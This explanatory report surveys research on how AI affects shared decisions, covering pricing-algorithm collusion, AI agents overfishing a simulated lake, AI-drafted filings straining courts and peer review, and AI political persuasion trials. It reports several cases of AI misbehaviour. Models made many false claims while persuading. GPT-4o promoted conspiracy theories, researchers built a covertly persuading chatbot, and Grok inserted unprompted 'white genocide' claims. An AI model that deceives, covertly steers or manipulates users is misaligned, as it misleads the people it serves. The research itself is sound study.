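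The best-known cases involve competitors that share data through the same software. The Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of using their confidential information to raise rents. A settlement limits RealPage to rental data at least 12 months old and places it under a court-appointed monitor, but does not require it to admit wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case.

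California has gone further with a law against shared pricing algorithms. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that drivers brought one of the first cases under the law in June 2026, against petrol station operators including Walmart and BP. The drivers allege that a shared AI tool raised petrol prices by as much as 22 cents a gallon. No court has tested the claim yet, and even if the drivers are right, the case concerns pooled data rather than separate agents that learn to avoid undercutting one another.

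Glad raised a possibility that falls between the two. If a provider trains its language model on what users type, and competing firms know that their confidential data will influence one another's recommendations, the firms could collude through the model. They would still have to know what they were contributing to. Garra's simulated damages worked because agents had to pay them based on the price, whether or not anyone had made an agreement. A law that worked the same way would have to define an illegally high price, which is much harder in a real market than in a simulation with a known demand formula.

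### Shared resources

Unlike the sellers in the pricing experiments, who did well by holding back, agents that draw on a shared resource may overuse it. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that even agents that are each aligned can together use up resources they may come to share, such as computing power and public databases. They conclude that groups of agents need institutions of their own. This is a position rather than an experimental finding.

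*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti, Jin and colleagues, describes an experiment in which five AI agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit, so they can take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. The agents can deplete the lake without any of them being especially greedy. If each takes 11 tonnes a month, the lake recovers to 90 tonnes after the first month, 70 after the second and 30 after the third, which is too little for everyone's catch in the fourth.

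Most of the models the researchers tested emptied the lake or ruined a similar shared resource. Even the most successful one sustained its resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attribute this largely to the agents' failure to work out how their choices would affect the group over time. An agent that wants the lake to last but miscalculates is still aligned in Christiano's sense. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well be better at predicting the effects of their choices.

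The agents overfished more when the researchers stopped them from discussing their plans between catches. They also did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These results support the view that capable, aligned AI will help people cooperate, although the agents still needed a setting that let them talk. Better foresight alone might not be enough if each agent worked for a different owner, because an owner who expects the others to overfish has little reason to leave fish for them.

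Cooperation among agents can also harm people outside the group. Five agents that can agree to limit their catch could use the same discussions to agree on a high price for the fish. An operator who wanted to protect both the lake and the customers would have to let the agents negotiate catch limits but stop them from negotiating prices.

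## Can institutions still learn from what people send them?

An office's attention is also a shared resource. Because AI makes text easy to produce, it can use up that attention as well as hide how much people care, as in the bypass consultation. Researchers have measured these problems in hiring, science and the courts, but there is much less evidence on public consultations.

### Why effort used to carry information

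In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer can learn about workers from something that has no value in itself, provided good workers find it easier to do than bad ones. A skilled programmer can read a job advertisement and quickly describe how she would do the work, while a weak one would need much longer and so is more likely to paste in a standard letter. The employer can then use tailored letters to find good programmers, even if the job involves no writing.

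Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and that 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones write a tailored letter. Out of 100 applicants, 40 strong and 10 weak ones write one, so an applicant who does has an 80% chance of being strong. If AI then lets applicants tailor letters with almost no effort, and the rates rise to 95% and 90%, about 92 of the 100 will send a tailored letter. Each of them will have only about a 51% chance of being strong, compared with 50% for an applicant picked at random.

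| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who tailor their letter | 80% | 95% |
| Weak applicants who tailor their letter | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that an applicant with a tailored letter is strong | 80% | 51% |
| Chance that an applicant without one is strong | 20% | 33% |

The average letter has improved, but it no longer helps the employer tell the two groups apart. She can still learn a little from a missing letter, though only 7.5% of applicants now omit one. She can also learn from anything in a letter she can check, such as a link to earlier work, regardless of who or what drafted the sentence around it.

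### Job applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs advertised between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and used click data to measure how long each applicant spent on the proposal.

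Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering their bid by $25.67. The average bid was about $149. In the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in score was worth only $14.85.

Employers had good reason to care less about the scores. In the earlier period, higher-scoring proposals took longer to write, and their writers were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Later, after the site had introduced its own AI writing tool, the score no longer predicted the rating. Proposals from that tool scored 11.88 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that took less time tended to score higher. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers can't see it. The site could show it to them, though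 applicants would presumably then learn to inflate it by leaving the page open.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing, because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired.

The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since real employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024. In the actual data, hired workers' job completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. The loss of information doesn't seem to have wrecked the market, though AI may also have helped weaker programmers do the work, which would hide some of the damage from worse hiring choices.

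On a rival account, help with writing makes real skills easier for employers to see. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that Wiles and colleagues found evidence against the signalling explanation in a similar setting. But on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, employers paid a premium for proposals that engaged with the particular job, and no detectable premium for more general qualities such as clear English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant skills.

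### Public comments

The best-known recent example of a public consultation comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, an unusually high number, according to a spokesperson quoted by Canary Media.

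A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by GovTech, used public records to trace those comments to CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI, and the agency's staff corroborated this. It is less clear how much of the text AI wrote, since Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped" to generate the emails. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that when staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency or didn't know about the message. Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but they don't establish whether it affected a handful of comments or thousands.

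The effect on the decision is uncertain too. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the board, while the *Los Angeles Times* wrote that they may have. An effect is plausible, since two members voting the other way would have reversed the result, but the close vote doesn't prove that the emails decided it. Twenty thousand people would also be only about one in 850 district residents. Even if every comment had been sincere, the board couldn't have inferred from the total what most residents wanted.

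This case differs from the bypass consultation, where everyone proved their identity and gave their real opinion. Here the main allegation is that somebody used people's names without their consent, which would be fraud with or without AI. CleanTechnica mentions similar allegations against CiviClick in North Carolina, in disputes over gas infrastructure. Neither case shows whether a large number of honest, AI-drafted comments would mislead officials.

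### Peer review

Scientific conferences rely on papers and on the reviews that help organisers choose among them, and AI can now write both. Much of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference that makes its reviews public.

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) applied an AI detector to 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of them. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. The study also compared pairs of similar papers in which only one had received an AI-assisted review, and the results suggested that such reviews raised a paper's chance of acceptance.

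Two years later, a different detector classified 21% of ICLR's 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI review scores with the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. If you pick an accepted paper and a rejected one at random, the average human score favours the accepted paper about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71%. This gap may overstate the difference in quality, because the decision-makers could see the reviews and may have ignored those that looked machine-written. At another conference, AAAI 2026, participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor points.

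Baumann and colleagues found a more serious problem when they gave an AI model papers with their AI reviews and asked for rewrites that were meant to be cosmetic. The new versions scored 0.45 points higher on average with AI reviewers. So if both authors and reviewers use AI, a good score may partly reflect how well the authors used it.

The number of papers is also growing quickly. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, report that ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers for its 2023 conference and 40,458 for 2027. They estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgements of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027.

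The earlier part of this decline seems to come from fewer papers standing out rather than from careless reviewing, since reviewers disagreed about individual papers no more in 2025 than in 2023. The share of ratings that meant a clear accept fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and more papers scored near the cutoff. AI could have produced this pattern by making ordinary papers more numerous or harder to tell from good ones, but Arbuzov and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

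Changes to the review process caused most of the damage in 2027. The share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points in one year, and noisier judgements accounted for only 0.7 of those points. The rest came from a coarser rating scale and a drop from four reviews per paper to about three. With three reviews on a four-point scale, about a fifth of all papers tied at the cutoff.

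### Courts and complaints bodies

A court can't infer much from a tidy complaint and has to examine the claim anyway, so complaints that are easier to write mostly take up more of its time. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer was about 11% for most of two decades and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

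Each case also involves more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, cases with a self-represented party averaged 23.3 docket entries (recorded steps such as motions and orders) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because there were also more of these cases, their total entries per court were 158% above the earlier average. Entries per case also rose in lawyers' cases, from 18.2 to 22.5. Cases took no longer to finish, either because courts had spare capacity or because they now spend less time on each document. The records don't show which.

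Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase in cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes, including rising household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025. It adds that the self-represented share had already risen from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, during an economic crisis.

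Debt is a poor explanation, because people who fall behind on a credit card mostly end up as defendants. Shah and Levy found that nearly all of the recent growth came from people bringing cases, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Weaker enforcement could push people to sue for themselves, but it can't explain why the share had already reached 14.5% in 2024.

Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, shows clearer signs of strain. It received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business. In 2025–26 it had already received 44,039 by the end of April, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*. In September 2026, *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads* (So,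 2026) reported that heavy caseloads and limited funding had led the tribunal to cut the time it gives parties to negotiate. Measures of how long cases take wouldn't show that reduction.

Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, considers AI the only reasonable explanation for the growth in its cases. When he tried ChatGPT, it prepared an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in less than 10 minutes, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The commission also notes that dismissal claims used to follow the labour market and stopped doing so at about the time AI tools spread. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports Hatcher saying that the growth was in traditional kinds of cases, not the kinds added by the commission's new legal powers.

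Unfair dismissal claims have risen by 41%, according to Proctor (2026), so about 29 of every 100 current claims are additional. Shannon and Rothfield (2026), in *Drowning in dismissal claims*, report the commission's preliminary finding that 40–50% of applicants in dismissal and related cases use AI. By a rough calculation, AI could account for the whole increase only if more than half of those users would not otherwise have applied. This is possible because the form takes only ten minutes, but many users would probably have applied anyway.

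### People who could not get a hearing before

If AI were mostly helping people file hopeless cases, a larger share of self-represented cases should now fail. Shah and Levy found little sign of this. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13% and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement, compared with about three dismissals per settlement before. For several hundred people a quarter, self-representation may have led to a settlement they would not otherwise have had.

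Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, is less encouraging about cases where people seem to have used AI. He collected 12,842 complaints from people representing themselves and flagged those with typical features of AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and favourite words. Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the rest. But courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the others. Outright wins were too rare to compare. Many citations may once have suggested careful preparation, but here the group with more citations had somewhat worse results. AI didn't necessarily harm these cases, since people with weak claims may be more likely to use it.

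People who hadn't appeared in the data before filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others, so a few habitual litigants can't account for the flagged ones. Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and flagged complaints were not significantly more likely to have a waiver, so they didn't come mainly from the poorest. Cohen-Sasson also argues that being heard has value even for people who lose. A judge has at least read their claim, which can't happen if they never manage to write it down.

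A worker in Australia used AI to win a dispute over casual employment (McNamara, 2026, *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission*). Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes both this case and that of another worker, whose use of AI cost them $1,230.

### Defences and the people they exclude

Most defences against large numbers of submissions make it harder to write in, so they can easily undo these gains. Identity checks are the obvious remedy for what seems to have happened in Los Angeles, because they stop one person from writing as hundreds of others. But they don't help when many honest people use AI, and they can deter people who lack the right documents or have a reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting her boss.

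A fee partly replaces the effort that AI removed, but people's willingness to pay it depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care. It may also deter fewer people than expected. Suing in an American federal court costs $405, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as their numbers grew. Combined with his filing counts, this implies that cases from people who paid rose by about 70%, and cases from people with a waiver by about 30%. Stopping the growth would take a much higher fee, which would mostly deter people who are too poor to pay comfortably but not poor enough for a waiver.

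AI detectors can flag immigrants who wrote every word themselves and miss practised AI users. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged non-native English speakers, and another study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The Fair Work Commission relies on disclosure instead. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) explains that since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document has had to say so, check the content and make specific declarations. People can still use AI under this rule, but checking a legal argument is hard for people who needed help to write one. The commission also moved its unfair dismissal process online in October 2026, according to *AI, admin, and accessibility* (McNamara, 2026).

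Some conferences have tried limiting submissions. ICLR 2027 allowed each author up to twenty papers, but only one of them could lack an author who was eligible to review and agreed to do so. This spreads the reviewing work, but it gives newcomers who aren't yet qualified to review fewer chances to submit than established researchers.

Offices can also use AI to decide what their staff read first. The paper-rewriting experiment suggests that this would disadvantage people who write without AI. If AI reviewers prefer text that an AI has polished, AI triage could put a rough, handwritten complaint at the bottom of the pile, which would give people another reason to use AI. The Fair Work Commission now uses AI for the initial sorting of enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions across a workplace, but rules out generative AI for decisions under the Fair Work Acts, according to APS AI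 Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*.

Redesigning the review process can reduce the burden on reviewers without restricting who can submit. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that authors first rank short summaries of one another's papers, with twenty readers per summary, and that only the top-ranked papers get full reviews. They estimate that this would take about 87 working years of expert time for ICLR 2027, compared with 188 for the conference's actual first round of reviews. Papers whose merits are hard to summarise would probably do worse under this system.

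Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour panels of randomly selected citizens, among other designs. An office that chooses whom to ask can't be overwhelmed with submissions, and an impostor is unlikely to be selected. Panels can also include people who would never write a letter. But they are a poor way to find people with an unusual amount at stake. Suppose 20 of the town's 20,000 adults will lose their gardens to the bypass, and the town invites 50 adults at random to discuss it. There is a 95% chance that none of the 20 will be on the panel. The town could invite them to address the panel, but it would first have to find out who they are, probably from letters they send in.

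## Is AI narrowing or steering public discussion?

An office can clear its backlog and still learn little about the public if AI has already influenced what people think and how they express it. AI might change people's political views, make what they say more alike, or draw readers and contributors away from the news sites, encyclopedias and forums that people on every side of an argument rely on. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a chatbot could, for example, put a local newspaper out of business without changing anyone's opinions.

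### Changing minds in trials

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the change.

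Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. This counts somewhat against the worry about personalised chatbots, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a trial with 900 people in which GPT-4 was more persuasive when given basic facts about the person it was arguing with. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word written message. None of these trials tested an assistant with months of information about its user.

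Support for well-known candidates seems harder to change. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who had opposed the candidate moved most, but seldom enough to change how they planned to vote. In similar trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opponents moved by about 10 points.

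AI can also out-argue experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it.

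Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to nothing detectable. One conversation therefore has little effect on what somebody thinks a year later. But a campaign might need the effect to last only a few days if the conversation took place just before an election.

### More claims and less accuracy

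The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. In the 2025 trials, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

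False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason chatbots persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News that a chatbot that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

People are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

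Developers can limit how effectively AI promotes conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tested different safeguards in separate experiments.

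| GPT-4o's safeguards | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, plus an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without an instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o was not clearly better, on average, at correcting conspiracy theories than at promoting them. The instruction reduced its ability to promote them by about two-thirds and barely reduced its ability to correct them. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points under the instruction, which shows that a model can mislead people with mostly accurate statements. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory without the instruction, a second conversation correcting its claims brought belief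 below its starting level.

These safeguards work only if the person running the model wants them. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies. This made the small model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign that wanted to mislead people wouldn't need a leading AI company's permission.

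### Correcting false beliefs

Persuasion can also make public debate better informed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who leaned towards a conspiracy theory, most of them strongly. In one of their two experiments, a conversation with AI reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation about something unrelated. Of those who started out thinking the theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false.

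The other experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version but by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Neither telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference. A single written message tailored to the person's reasons worked nearly as well as a conversation. Many believers evidently respond to evidence that addresses the reasons they gave. The researchers suggest that people might be as persuasive as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, though few people know enough about any given theory to do so.

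AI can also expose people to other views, as in the experiment where an assistant suggested more understanding messages to Americans arguing about gun control. But participants in all of these studies had agreed to take part, and the researchers chose the AI's goal. People who like a theory may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, participants rated the version that argued for their theory as more collaborative and informative than the version that argued against it. A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward it for misleading people.

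### When nobody assigns the conversation

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people noticed immediately. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler attempt would work better.

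The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

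Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 voters in 100. Covert argument would have shifted an estimated one in 100, though the data are also consistent with no shift.

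Part of the difference arose because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. Even after an economic news story and suggested topics were added to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the group never did. Adjusting for people who received no argument roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The weakness of the arguments explains this remaining factor of about five. The covert chatbot usually mentioned basic income briefly while discussing something else, and many people had weeks to forget it before the final survey, whereas the open conversation came immediately before the questions.

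Trials that assign people a political conversation therefore exaggerate the effect of AI in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Out of every 10,000 conversations, about 575 touched on politics, policy or social issues, about 51 concerned elections or voting, and only one asked for a voting recommendation. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations, so even a weak effect could matter in a close election.

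The experiment mostly tested whether a chatbot can slip an argument into an unrelated conversation. Slanted answers may have more influence when people raise the subject themselves. In the third week, before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Compared with participants who got a balanced account, those whose chatbot was told to present social media more favourably shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and by 0.10 when asked again three weeks later. That effect is several times larger than the covert one, although the researchers again had to pay people to raise the subject.

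A company that covertly persuades its users might also lose customers. People in the covert group thought the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it as much as the others did. A company could try harder, for instance by training the model to persuade, but this would make the attempt easier to detect. The shortage of political conversations limits the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, because a chatbot can't correct a false belief that its user never mentions.

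### Do people who write with AI sound alike?

An AI assistant can influence public discussion by suggesting what people write, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories.

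Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used old models and studied short fiction rather than political debate. Also in 2024, Padmakumar and He found a similar effect in argumentative essays. Essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they wrote with GPT-3, a base model without that training. This gives some support to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' claim that alignment training contributes to sameness.

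Newer results are more mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI made writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content unchanged. That would be a fairly mild loss for public debate, because debate can still work when people use the same phrases to make different points.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 student essays under five conditions. AI improved the essays and made them more alike in some respects, but they varied more in how many perspectives they considered. The same model reduced variation in depth of argument with one prompt and increased it with a more specific one. These measures concern an essay's structure, so they can miss sameness in its ideas. For example, two students might each consider three perspectives but get the same three from the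 model. The study also didn't observe students working back and forth with an assistant, as they would at home.

How much AI narrows discussion seems to depend on how people use it. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may pull many writers towards the same ideas, while several assistants with different roles could widen the range of ideas but might distract the writer. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments leave a person in charge of the writing. Their results may be a poor guide to a future in which AI does most of the work and a person contributes at only one stage.

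A writing assistant can also steer opinion, even when users don't argue about politics with it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with the help of an opinionated model and then reported views closer to the model's. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry more about AI's effect on framing (which part of a situation people treat as the problem and which responses seem reasonable) than about AI converting whole populations to one ideology, which they don't expect.

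In the case of the town's bypass, an assistant's framing could matter even if it makes every letter clearer and better argued. Suppose the route would cut off a footpath that children use to get to school, and each letter-writer has a 2% chance of mentioning it. If 100 residents write independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one letter mentions the path. If they all use an assistant that organises each letter around traffic, noise and cost, and this lowers the chance to 0.2% per letter, the chance that officials hear about the path falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, and the effect could also go the other way. If the assistant asked every resident how the road would affect their daily journeys, far more of them might mention the path.

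Competition may push developers to make models less uniform, because a model that always proposes the same ideas isn't much use for scientific discovery. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that this pressure will reach government communications, legal work or everyday questions, where people often prefer a safe and consistent answer. People may also fail to notice a narrowing if it changes what they want, as *Memetic Capture* argues, so a lack of complaints isn't good evidence that nothing has been lost.

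### What happens to shared sources

When AI answers a question directly, the reader has less reason to visit the site the answer came from. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google results pages with an AI summary, participants clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. The summary may not account for the whole gap, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle. The figures also cover sites of every kind, so they don't show how many readers news organisations lost.

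In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It blamed AI answers in search results and young people looking for information on social video platforms, but it had no comparison group to separate the two effects. Wikipedia can probably manage with fewer readers, but it recruits its volunteer editors and donors from its readership.

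The evidence on how much people contribute is stronger. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with similar sites they expected ChatGPT to affect less. These were Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the average quality of posts didn't change, so the site wasn't just losing repetitive questions.

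A programmer who asks a chatbot probably gets an answer sooner. But an answer on Stack Overflow also helped others who later had the same problem, and other programmers could correct it in public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that AI-written posts may drive people away from forums by making them doubt that they are talking to a person. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Chatbots may replace less political discussion than programming discussion, because people often argue about politics for company or recognition, which a private answer doesn't provide.

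Relying on one good source can make a group less reliable even while it makes each member better informed. Suppose 101 residents vote on a factual question, such as whether a bypass will reduce traffic in the town centre. If each has a 60% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all accept the answer of a model that is right 90% of the time, each resident is right more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes. If only 20 of them rely on the model and the rest decide independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

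Real residents were never independent, though. If they had all relied on a local newspaper that was right 80% of the time, switching to the model would be an improvement. But a chatbot's mistakes are harder to catch than a newspaper's, because its answers are private. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. This would work best when everyone gets the same answers, and less well when an assistant tailors its answers to months of conversations with one person.

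## Do people hand their own judgement to AI?

The company that runs a chatbot can see private conversations that outsiders can't. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic. The other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

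They wanted to know how often a conversation risks leaving someone with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions at odds with their values, a risk they call situational disempowerment potential. In their example, a man is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, which would distort his beliefs. He might know the facts but yield to the assistant's view that the economy matters more than wildlife, which would distort his value judgement. Or he might know the facts and his own values but, short of time, ask the assistant to draft a public comment and send one that misstates his position. This last problem doesn't arise in the bypass thought experiment, where every letter gives its sender's real view.

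### Rating conversations that nobody reads

To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues used AI models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. Claude Opus 4.5 then used written definitions to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For distortion of beliefs, letting a mistaken statistic pass counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. Opus also described the behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers worked from the counts and summaries.

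Anthropic's own account of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

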